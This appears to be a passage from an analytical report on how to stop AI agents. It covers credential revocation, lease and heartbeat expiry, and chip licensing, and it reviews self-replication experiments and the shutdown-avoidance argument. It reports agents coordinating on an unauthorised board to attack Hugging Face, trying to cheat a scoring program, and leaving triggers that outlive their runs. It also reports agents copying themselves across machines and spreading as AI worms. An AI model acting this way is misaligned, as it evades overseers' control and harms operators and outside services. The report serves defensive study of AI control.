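Nothing obvious would prompt the mail service to step in, because it receives only a valid token. According to Blycha and colleagues, current identity protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

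The accountant also has to know that the three tokens exist. Under pressure, most people would probably end the most visible process first. If that process is the original agent, its transcript may hold the best list of sub-agents and credentials, and ending it erases the list if the harness kept the transcript only in working memory. A better order would be to block the agent from starting sub-agents or requesting credentials, copy the list, and then cancel the credentials and end the processes.

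Refusing model calls would be even quicker. All eleven instances probably use the firm's account with the model's developer, so cancelling one key would cut them all off from the model. Only scripts that were already running would continue.

If an agent starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, there are 111 instances, including the original. A third level brings the total to 1,111.

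The company that launched the agents can't always cancel the credentials they hold. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that after OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack, it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Agents that inherit each other's work

In the attack on Hugging Face, it was hard to separate one agent's work from another's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched these agents separately and meant to keep them isolated, so there was no chain of parent agents and sub-agents for it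 to trace.

The agents organised themselves anyway. One called PHASEONE[big] gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

PHASEONE[big] inherited its project from an earlier agent with the same task, which had set up the board and started researching how to cheat the test's scoring program. About ten hours later, the earlier agent gave PHASEONE[big] a file of its findings. After that, ending the earlier agent would probably have made little difference, because a second instance had its notes and was directing the work.

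Some agents also left behind triggers that activated when an agent submitted its task. The triggers sent information about the scoring program back to the board after that agent had stopped running.

Still, ending the instances that coordinate the others may help. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped significantly. The investigators also attribute the drop to the attack's failure to find anything useful about the scoring program, so the episode doesn't show that removing coordinators is enough to stop a group.

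Hugging Face observed the same group from outside and saw a swarm of short-lived sandboxes with a command system that kept moving itself between public services. By the time a defender blocks an address in such an attack, it may already be out of use.

Shutting down an agent can't undo some of its effects. The building-supplies firm can't unsend 135 emails. It can apologise to the suppliers, but one of them may already have paid, and another may have decided to buy its cement elsewhere.

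### The odds of stopping every copy

If an attempt to stop a group of agents misses each copy with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all *n* copies is 0.99ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of stopping all in one pass | Average number missed | Chance of stopping all in two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 | 0.90 |

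A method that stops one agent 99% of the time will almost never stop all of 1,000 agents in a single pass. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it could miss only about one agent in 9,500.

A second search helps a great deal if the misses are independent, because the probability of missing a copy both times is then 0.0001. But the usual reasons for missing a copy don't go away between searches. If the list of machines omits a whole data centre, a second search from the same list will miss it again.

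A shared control point, such as a model host that all the copies need, can stop them all at once. If the host's refusal to run them works with probability 0.99, that is the chance of stopping every copy, whether there are ten or a thousand. If the refusal fails, every copy survives. For a thousand copies, the average number of survivors is ten, the same as if each copy were stopped independently with probability 0.99. Independent failures would leave roughly ten survivors nearly every time, while a shared host usually leaves none but has a one in a hundred chance of leaving all 1,000.

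The better arrangement depends on what a surviving copy can do. If each survivor sends a few bad emails, the harm depends on the average number of survivors, and the two arrangements are about equal. If a single survivor can make more copies, ten survivors are nearly as bad as a thousand, so the shared switch is much safer.

Real cases mix the two kinds of failure. If *s* is the chance of a shared fault that defeats the whole attempt, and *m* is the chance of missing each copy otherwise, then:

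P(all stopped) = (1 − s) × (1 − m)ⁿ

If *s* is 0.05, the chance never rises above 0.95, no matter how many passes the responders make or how small *m* becomes. Copies of one model are especially likely to share faults, since they have the same weights and often the same instructions. The halting text that Lee and colleagues tested worked far better on some models than others, so trying it on a thousand copies of a resistant model might not give a thousand independent chances.

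### When all the copies need one host

The calculation for independent copies may overstate how hard it is to shut down today's agents. Most of the strongest models run only on servers controlled by their developers or a few cloud companies, so the company running the model could cut off every copy of an agent's harness by refusing its requests, even if the agent had spread those copies across a thousand stolen machines.

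This is a strong reply, and it's probably right for most agents in commercial use. But it requires the host to recognise which requests to refuse. If the copies use stolen accounts, they look like ordinary customers, and the host must either pick them out or cut off everybody. Many harnesses can also switch to another company's model by changing a setting, so several hosts may have to refuse. A host can also lose track of its own systems. OpenAI found another version of its research model still running four days after it had ordered a stop.

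The reply fails altogether for weights that are already on somebody else's machine.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its power to stop the model. It can take down the file, withdraw the licence or release a better version, but none of these steps disables copies that other people have already downloaded. Each copy can also run as many instances as its owner's hardware allows, so even an accurate count of downloads would not measure how many agents exist.

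*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests dangerous AI capabilities, in which researchers told agents to copy a model to another machine. In a small share of successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Nobody had suggested the download. If an agent is built on published weights, those weights can still be downloaded after responders have deleted every copy they can find.

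Hardware still sets a limit, because a cloud company can close the account of someone who rents its chips to run a published model. But hardware can also be inexpensive to buy. Two researchers at Anthropic bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes for $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them, at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. A 500-token reply would take more than 21 minutes. That's too slow for a chatbot, but it might be fast enough for an agent when nobody is waiting for a reply.

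### What models can do in tests

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's control, setting up a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. They tested five frontier models and found that none posed a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving fast. On 15 of the 20 task families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests. The institute also warned that passing every part wouldn't prove a model could carry out the whole sequence.

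Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2026. Each agent had to break into a machine, install a working model there and get a response from the model. The published success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused. The last column here gives the rates with those runs included.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 81% | 73% |
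| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen agents, which run on a family of models with published weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights stay with their developers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

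In a longer trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the third made a fourth in India, all in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. They had set up all the targets in advance, each with a single easy flaw and no defences.

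Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 machines. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In fifteen runs of a week each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and reached as many as seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and none had active defences, so a worm on a real network would have to search harder and would be easier to notice. (The researchers deliberately didn't teach it to hide.)

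Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices. They tested agents on a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, installed a smaller model on all eight machines. In the fifth, it installed the model on seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The report adds that notes passed from one generation of agents to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%.

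The claim drew objections within a day. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, argued that the experiments involved no self-replication or hacking and that the setup had been engineered to succeed. He has a point about this trial. The devices had an open connection that required no login, which Zhou and Freeman acknowledge makes their result an upper limit. GLM-5.2 was installing a different model, and it ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have ended the whole trial, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the network without a central off switch that Zhou and Freeman warn about. Kurtzer's objection doesn't apply to the Qwen chain, where each copy ran on the machine it had taken over and attacked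 the next one.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting, based on two 2025 studies, RepliBench and one with more positive results. After the 2026 experiments, "speculative" understates the evidence that models can copy themselves across poorly defended machines. The review also found that neither study showed a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, such as paying for computing power and avoiding detection. That finding still seems right, and the 2026 experiments didn't show this either.

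All these researchers told their agents to spread. The incidents of July 2026, by contrast, happened outside a planned replication test. The group could grow without any agent copying a model's weights, because OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the message board and joined in.

While test results for autonomous replication improved, developers gave them less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy at first treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that trigger. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

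### Removal against copying

Once copies can make more copies, the responders are in a race. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours when nobody interferes. Each copy then produces new ones at an average rate of ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116 an hour. Over a lifetime of *L* hours it produces 0.116 × *L* of them. The population shrinks only if that number is below one, so:

L < 6 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 8.7 hours

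If responders remove copies after twelve hours on average, each leaves 1.4 successors and the population keeps growing, though it now takes about 21 hours to double. If they get the average down to six hours, each leaves 0.7. A population of 1,000 then halves about every fourteen hours and takes between five and six days to fall to one. (These times assume that a copy is equally likely to be found at any age.)

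The experiments suggest very different replication speeds. The Qwen chain took about 54 minutes for each step. If every copy kept making new ones at that pace, responders would have to remove copies within 77 minutes on average to stop the population growing. But each step had a target waiting, and most attempts in the wider set of tests failed. The worm that Guan and colleagues built went from one machine to about 21 in a week. Its doubling time averaged 38 hours, so responders would have to remove copies within 55 hours on average. It probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of machines. Zhou and Freeman expect a network of household devices to take days to double. If doubling took three days, copies could last just over four days on average and the population would still shrink.

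Four days is less time than it sounds, because a copy's lifetime begins when it starts running, and it may go unnoticed for some time. Hugging Face took about two days to cut off OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until eight days after the break-in. A population that doubles every three days grows more than sixfold in eight days.

### Worms and botnets

Security teams have been trying for decades to stop large numbers of copies. Their quickest successes came when all the copies depended on something the teams could seize.

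In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Each new copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer. When Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, copies all over the world began to quit without anyone having to find the infected machines. But files already encrypted stayed encrypted, and variants without the check soon appeared.

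A botnet is a network of infected machines that an outsider controls. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers that controlled the Emotet botnet, then used its own update system to remove it from infected machines that April. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was harder to clear. An industry group blocked the web addresses its makers could have used to send it commands, so it did far less damage than people had feared. But hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it in 2015, because blocking the commands did not remove the worm.

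Patching is slower, but it stops conventional worms from spreading because they rely on a fixed set of flaws. WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. An AI-driven worm can look for a different flaw on each machine, so no single patch would stop it.

An agent that copies itself may also lack a central server to seize. In the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, copies on machines with powerful graphics chips ran the model and answered requests from copies on weaker machines. If a machine running the model went offline, the requests moved to another. The researchers conclude that disabling any subset of infected machines would leave the worm working. This seems too strong, because disabling every machine that ran the model would leave the other copies with no model to answer their requests.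 Defenders would have far fewer of these machines to find, though some were outside the test network when the worm began.

Ordinary criminals already often target the household devices that worry Zhou and Freeman. The Kimwolf botnet has infected more than two million devices, and two-thirds of the infections are Android TV boxes with no built-in security, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Anthropic estimates, according to 华尔街见闻, that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, each on a group of fifteen boxes. The whole network would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a data centre holds. Stopping the copies would be hard because they would be running in the homes of people who mostly don't know that a television box can be infected.

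*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that familiar defences would still work against an AI worm. Dividing a network into sections, cancelling credentials, isolating infected machines and patching flaws all block the routes it spreads by, even if its original server is gone. Surviving copies can reinfect a cleaned machine, so defenders need to close the worm's way in before they put the machine back online.

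## What happens when no command can arrive

A stop command can't reach an undiscovered copy of an AI agent, a server behind a broken network link or a drone whose receiver is off. Designers therefore have to decide before release what a system will do when it receives no commands. If they don't, it will usually carry on, because most software keeps running until something ends it.

A system can continue unless someone tells it to stop, as an ordinary program does. It can stop unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Or it can carry a rule, such as a limit on height, time or money, and stop when it breaks that rule. Designers can also combine these approaches.

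For roughly its first ten minutes of free flight, the D-21B kept flying unless the launch control officer destroyed it, with altitude destruct as a back-up. Once the receiver was off, only on-board rules could end the flight early. Altitude destruct was the only such rule until the NRO added the 40-mile rule after the loss of November 1969. The drone never needed renewed permission to keep flying. The closest equivalent to a permission that expired was its fuel, which lasted about a hundred minutes, and nobody could extend that time.

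Renewal would hardly have worked for the D-21B, because even a perfect mission included more than an hour of silence. A system can treat silence as a sign of trouble only if silence is unusual. Silence is unusual for an agent that contacts a model in a data centre at every step, so renewal may suit agents much better than it would have suited the drone.

### Leases

Computer scientists developed renewal to solve a problem with shared files. In the 1980s, networked workstations kept local copies of files from a central server because fetching a file every time was slow. Before changing a file, the server could request that each workstation give up its copy. But a crashed workstation would never respond, so the server might wait forever.

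*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) puts a time limit on each workstation's copy of a file. A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless renewed. In the paper's example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. If it opens the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check with the server. To install a new version, the server waits until every leaseholder has approved the change or its lease has expired, so a crashed workstation delays the change by ten seconds at most.

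An operator who uses a lease doesn't need a reply to a stop command. If they stop renewing a ten-second lease, they know ten seconds later that the permission has ended. Gray and Cheriton describe this as drawing conclusions from the passage of time, "possibly in the absence of communication".

Short leases added little traffic on the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured. Ten-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date by 90% compared with checking every time. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than it would have been with leases that never expired.

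The method needs reasonably accurate clocks. If the workstation's clock runs slow, or the server's runs fast, the workstation may keep using a lease that the server thinks has ended. The opposite errors only cause extra checks. Designers can allow for this by having the holder treat its lease as slightly shorter than the one the server granted:

holder's lease = server's lease − delivery time − allowance for clock error

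The method also assumes that the holder obeys. Gray and Cheriton exclude "Byzantine" failures, in which a machine behaves arbitrarily or dishonestly. That assumption is safer for a workstation's file store than for an AI agent, which might disobey if compromised.

### Fifteen minutes, renewed every five

Suppose the invoice agent has a 15-minute lease and renews it every five minutes, which resets the time left to 15 minutes. At 9 p.m. the accountant blocks further renewals. The agent can run until 9:15 if it had just renewed, or until 9:10 if it was just about to renew. On average, it runs for another 12.5 minutes.

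The same margin protects a healthy agent when the network fails. In the worst case, the outage starts just before a renewal, when the lease has ten minutes left, so an agent that keeps retrying survives any outage shorter than that. An outage of 10 to 15 minutes may stop the agent, depending on when it starts, and a longer one always will.

For a lease of length *L* renewed every *R* minutes:

time running after renewals end = between *L* − *R* and *L*

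longest outage the agent is sure to survive = *L* − *R*

The same quantity appears in both lines because an agent that receives nothing can't tell a withheld renewal from a broken network. Renewing more often helps a little. An 11-minute lease renewed every minute gives the same ten-minute protection and ends within 11 minutes instead of 15, but it requires five times as many messages. Beyond that gain, stopping the agent faster causes more false stops.

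The table shows how many, assuming for illustration that the link to the renewal service fails 50 times a year and that outages last five minutes on average, with most shorter than that and a few much longer (an exponential distribution).

| Lease | Renewed every | Time running after renewals end | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 2–3 minutes | 30 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 4 |
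| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20–30 minutes | 0.4 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40–60 minutes | 0.004 |

Long leases would probably do worse than this in practice, since large cloud failures can last for hours. If the renewal service fails, all the agents that depend on it stop at about the same time.

A lease doesn't detect faults. If a server renews it automatically all night, an agent that is emailing suppliers about imaginary debts keeps its permission until a supplier phones the firm. Asking a person to approve each renewal isn't realistic either, because five invoice instances renewing every five minutes would need 120 approvals in two hours. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests cause fatigue and lead to broad "remember my approval" grants, while infrequent ones let an agent keep authority it should have lost. A firm could instead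 make renewal depend on an automatic check, such as how many emails the agent has sent since the last check. This adds a rule to the lease, but the rule will catch only the faults that somebody thought of.

### Heartbeats and short-lived credentials

A heartbeat is a small message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it's still running. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed specification, each agent declares its own interval. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies anyone watching. The extra time allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. The label means only that heartbeats have stopped arriving, so an unreachable agent may still be working.

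In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), heartbeats go the other way, from a parent agent to its sub-agents. The parent signs a new heartbeat every ten seconds. A sub-agent must attach one to its proof of identity whenever it uses a service, and the service rejects any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old. If an operator shuts down the parent, all its descendants lose access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error, without anyone having to find them first. The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check still works when the central login system is unreachable.

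This would have solved most of the accountant's problem with the three sub-agents that kept their twelve-hour tokens. In 40 seconds they would have sent fewer than one email on average, instead of up to 540.

Deochake compared the scheme with ordinary hour-long tokens by shutting down the parent of five working agents. With the tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then no more. In another test, an agent was told to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It made ten attempts, and the check refused them all. When the only defence was guardrails in the agent's own software, an agent given the same instruction made 20 calls after the cut-off.

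Here too, stopping faster means more false stops. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, services wrongly refused 1.11% of requests when they required a heartbeat from the last ten seconds. Extending the limit to 30 seconds reduced this to 0.15%.

The weak point is the parent's signing key. Anyone who steals it can produce valid heartbeats until every service is told to stop trusting the key, and telling them requires a working network. A parent that misbehaves but keeps running also continues to produce heartbeats, so someone has to notice the fault and shut the parent down.

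Simple expiry is more common. According to Deochake, standard access tokens last 15 to 60 minutes, and short-lived certificates, another kind of credential, last 5 to 15. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that such limits suit people but not software, because the possible harm depends on speed as well as time:

calls after permission is withdrawn ≤ calls per second × seconds until expiry

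In the last minute before a token expires, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a set number of operations, such as 50, however fast the agent works. In his simulation, the agent made exactly 50 unauthorised calls under this limit, 6,000 with a one-minute lease, and 500 when an immediate cancellation took five seconds to arrive.

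Those results follow almost directly from the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the arithmetic more than they test it. A limit on operations also leaves a gap, because an agent that makes one call a day could use a 50-call credential for seven weeks. It makes sense to limit both time and operations, though neither limit helps much if the next call is a large payment.

Few agent systems seem to do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while an agent is running or to make them expire.

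### Who enforces the expiry

A developer could write a line in the harness that makes the agent quit after 15 minutes without a renewal. If the agent can edit files on that machine, it can delete the line, set the clock back, or start a copy from a version without the line. Even an agent with no hostile motive might delete the line while fixing whatever keeps interrupting the job it was told to finish.

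Ordinary bugs can also defeat an internal timer. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined the stop controls in several agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build harnesses. Cancellations and timeouts could leave work running, and a person's refusal of an action could arrive too late to prevent it. These gaps appeared when an agent took several actions at once. In realistic tasks, current models mostly took important actions one at a time, so the gaps rarely mattered. The repair that worked on every framework was a gate outside the framework, between the agent and its tools. For actions that had to pass through it, the gate closed every gap the study measured.

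Something other than the agent has to enforce the expiry. The mail service can reject an expired token, the model's host can block further calls, and in principle a chip can stop computing. On the D-21B, pressure switches enforced the altitude rule without relying on the navigation computer. The 40-mile rule was weaker in this respect because it ran on the navigation computer, whose arithmetic had failed in November 1969.

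### Licences that expire on the chip

A copy of a model on somebody's own machine can keep running without a renewal from anyone. Services can refuse its requests, but it can still attack machines that don't check credentials properly. Only the hardware it runs on could enforce expiry.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how a chip could enforce a lease. The scheme, called offline licensing, would work like this:

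1. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip, a licence number and a number of clock cycles, and signs it with a secret key.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether anyone has already used the licence.
3. The chip counts down the cycles as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives a new licence.

His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, it lasts just under a week. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand.

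A regulator could then halt computing by not issuing new licences, a mechanism that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares to a "controllable pause button". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would also allow an unlicensed chip to run at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for operations, memory use and power, which engineers could adapt to enforce a licence. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware update (a change to a chip's built-in software) could add licensing to existing chips within a year, if they had common security features that the H100 appears to have.

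Owners could get round the licensing scheme by saving up licences. Someone with ten unused week-long licences could run a chip for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they get more. An owner could also tamper with the counter or exploit a flaw in the firmware, and anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences.

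Older chips are a bigger gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that full hardware controls will arrive mainly in new chips, while older ones will keep running for years with few or none. The cheap television boxes that could host a small model don't use data-centre chips. A chip licence is also a poor way to stop one agent, because it stops everything else on the chip and may take a week to work.

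The US Congress has been considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has smuggled them. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the bill's options include periodic audits and chips that signal their location, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Even location signals would only show where a chip was and would not give it a licence that expires.

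The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking.

### Rockets and drones that act alone

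On many newer rockets, an automatic flight safety system takes over the safety officer's decision. It uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to calculate where the rocket is and where its debris would fall. If the rocket breaks a rule that engineers stored before launch, such as a boundary around a populated area, the system fires the charges without needing a radio link. SpaceX first relied on an automatic system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

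These rules work because engineers can define a dangerous rocket by its position and speed, and can draw the boundary on a map months before the launch. A breach of an agent's spending or email limit is just as clear, but an agent can also send one damaging email while staying within every limit.

Older US range safety rules also limited how long a rocket could keep flying after controllers lost its tracking data. Operators had to calculate a "data loss flight time", the shortest time in which the rocket could go from its normal path to a place where it could endanger the public. If the data was still missing after that time, controllers had to end the flight.

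A firm could choose the length of a lease in the same way, by estimating how quickly the agent could go from normal work to serious harm. The invoice agent can't move money, so it might have to send bad emails for an hour before the harm was serious. An agent that can make payments could do serious harm in less than a second. No practical lease is that short, so the bank or the firm has to check each payment before it goes through.

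Most uncrewed aircraft try to return home when they lose their control link. A military drone typically circles or flies a stored route while its operators try to reconnect, and many consumer drones climb to a set height and return to their take-off point. This is a sensible default because lost links are common and usually harmless, and destroying the aircraft every time would be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

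The rule still has to work when the link fails. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return routine, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

The D-21B couldn't land, so it had no comparable option. An agent is usually more like the Fire Scout, because its owner wants to keep its work and can often restart the agent. But an agent may have no obvious safe state to return to, and stopping partway through a task can leave problems behind.

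### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent's lease ends just after a bank accepts a $40,000 payment but before the agent records it. The next agent sees the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. *Stop Means Stop* found this kind of duplication when frameworks replayed interrupted work. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference so the bank can reject a repeat.

A database migration can fail more visibly. If an agent stops after converting 2.6 million of four million customer records to a new format, the old program can't read the converted records and the new program can't read the rest. The firm may have to close its website until someone finishes or reverses the work. A database can usually undo a small change that is interrupted, but a migration across several systems rarely fits into one such change. Engineers therefore work in batches, record their progress, and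 keep the old data until the end.

In a hospital, an agent might cancel a patient's old prescription and lose its lease before entering the replacement, leaving the patient with neither. Reversing the order risks a double dose, so the pharmacy system should make both changes or neither. An agent that monitors patients is harder to stop safely, because leaving patients unmonitored is dangerous. When its lease expires, an alarm should sound and the task should pass to a nurse, which helps only if the ward has a nurse free.

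These examples support the advice in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) that organisations should plan for a shutdown before one happens. But they don't show that agents should keep running whenever contact fails. An agent that has started paying false invoices, for example, does more damage by finishing than by stopping partway.

A safe wind-down state avoids much of the harm. With a 15-minute lease, an agent that had gone ten minutes without a renewal would start nothing new. It would finish or undo its current step, record where it had stopped and alert a person. If a renewal arrived in the last five minutes, the agent would resume work. Otherwise, services would refuse all its requests at 15 minutes, even if it hadn't finished winding down.

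The wind-down relies on the agent's cooperation, but the final cut-off doesn't. A compromised agent could use the extra five minutes to do harm, so during that time services should accept only actions such as completing a batch, cancelling an order or raising an alarm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests another approach, in which agents take tentative actions that the system can reverse if permission is later refused. That would suit database changes far better than emails, which nobody can take back once they've been read.

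A good wind-down also makes shorter leases affordable. Suppose the outages are the same as before and an agent develops two real faults a year, each costing $200 a minute after the operator blocks renewals. The table adds the cost of those faults to the cost of false stops.

| Lease | Yearly cost if a false stop costs $50 | If it costs $500 | If it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $2,500 | $16,200 | $153,000 |
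| 15 minutes | $5,200 | $7,100 | $26,400 |
| 30 minutes | $10,000 | $10,200 | $12,000 |
| 60 minutes | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If each false stop leaves a broken migration that costs $5,000 to repair, the half-hour lease is the cheapest of the four. If a wind-down cuts that cost to $50, the three-minute lease becomes the cheapest, and a faulty agent keeps running for at most three minutes instead of thirty.

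## Whether an agent will let itself be stopped

The D-21B could fail to receive a destruct command, but it could not try to avoid one, because no system on board compared continuing the flight with destroying itself. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it could choose steps to avoid being stopped.

Researchers often say that such an agent "prefers" to keep running. They mean only that it reliably chooses to, whether or not it has feelings.

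### The argument that agents will avoid shutdown

The standard argument, which Steve Omohundro made in 2008, doesn't assume a survival instinct. It treats survival as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps an agent reach its other goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, repeat Stuart Russell's short version: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The full argument has more steps:

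1. An agent chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. For most goals, an agent can achieve more while it is running than after it has shut down.
3. So for most goals, avoiding shutdown serves the goal.
4. A capable agent can work this out, and will sometimes have the means to act on it.
5. So capable agents will tend to avoid shutdown, whatever their goals.

The first step describes an idealised agent that consistently pursues a single goal. A language model produces text that its training has made likely, and it may not behave this way. But developers train agents to finish tasks, so the description probably fits better as agents improve.

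The second step is hard to deny when an agent has unfinished work, though an invoice agent that has already delivered its summary gains nothing by staying on. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that most goals an agent might learn would give it a reason to stay on. They start with any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice in an unfamiliar situation. If the reward for shutting down is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, staying on becomes the better choice, provided the agent values the future enough. With ten such states, there are about ten sets of rewards that make staying on the better choice for each one that makes shutdown better.

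That ratio matters only if training is equally likely to produce any of them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it isn't, because models apply what they learn to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour some shutdown requests will probably honour others.

Thorstad also objects to the final step. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and avoiding shutdown could serve one goal while damaging another. The argument therefore gives agents a reason to avoid shutdown but doesn't establish how strong that reason is or whether training outweighs it. An outside stopping mechanism targets the fourth step by leaving the agent without the means to avoid shutdown.

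### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the disposition that would solve the problem. A corrigible agent cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even if its goal gives it a reason not to. In the summary by Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, such an agent:

- shuts down when asked
- doesn't try to prevent the request
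- doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown
- makes sure that any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands
- otherwise pursues its normal goal

It's difficult to meet all of these requirements at once by adjusting rewards. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to an agent and shutting down is worth nothing. The agent then has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If its designers make shutdown worth 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. At 10 it is indifferent between the two, but then it has no reason to keep the button working and might delete the button's code while tidying up. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and concluded that none had been shown to meet all the requirements.

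An obedient agent may also fail to shut down completely. *Human Control*, a formal treatment from 2023, distinguishes whether the agent decides to obey from whether the system and its sub-agents have actually shut down. The invoice agent, for example, could obey at once but leave four sub-agents running.

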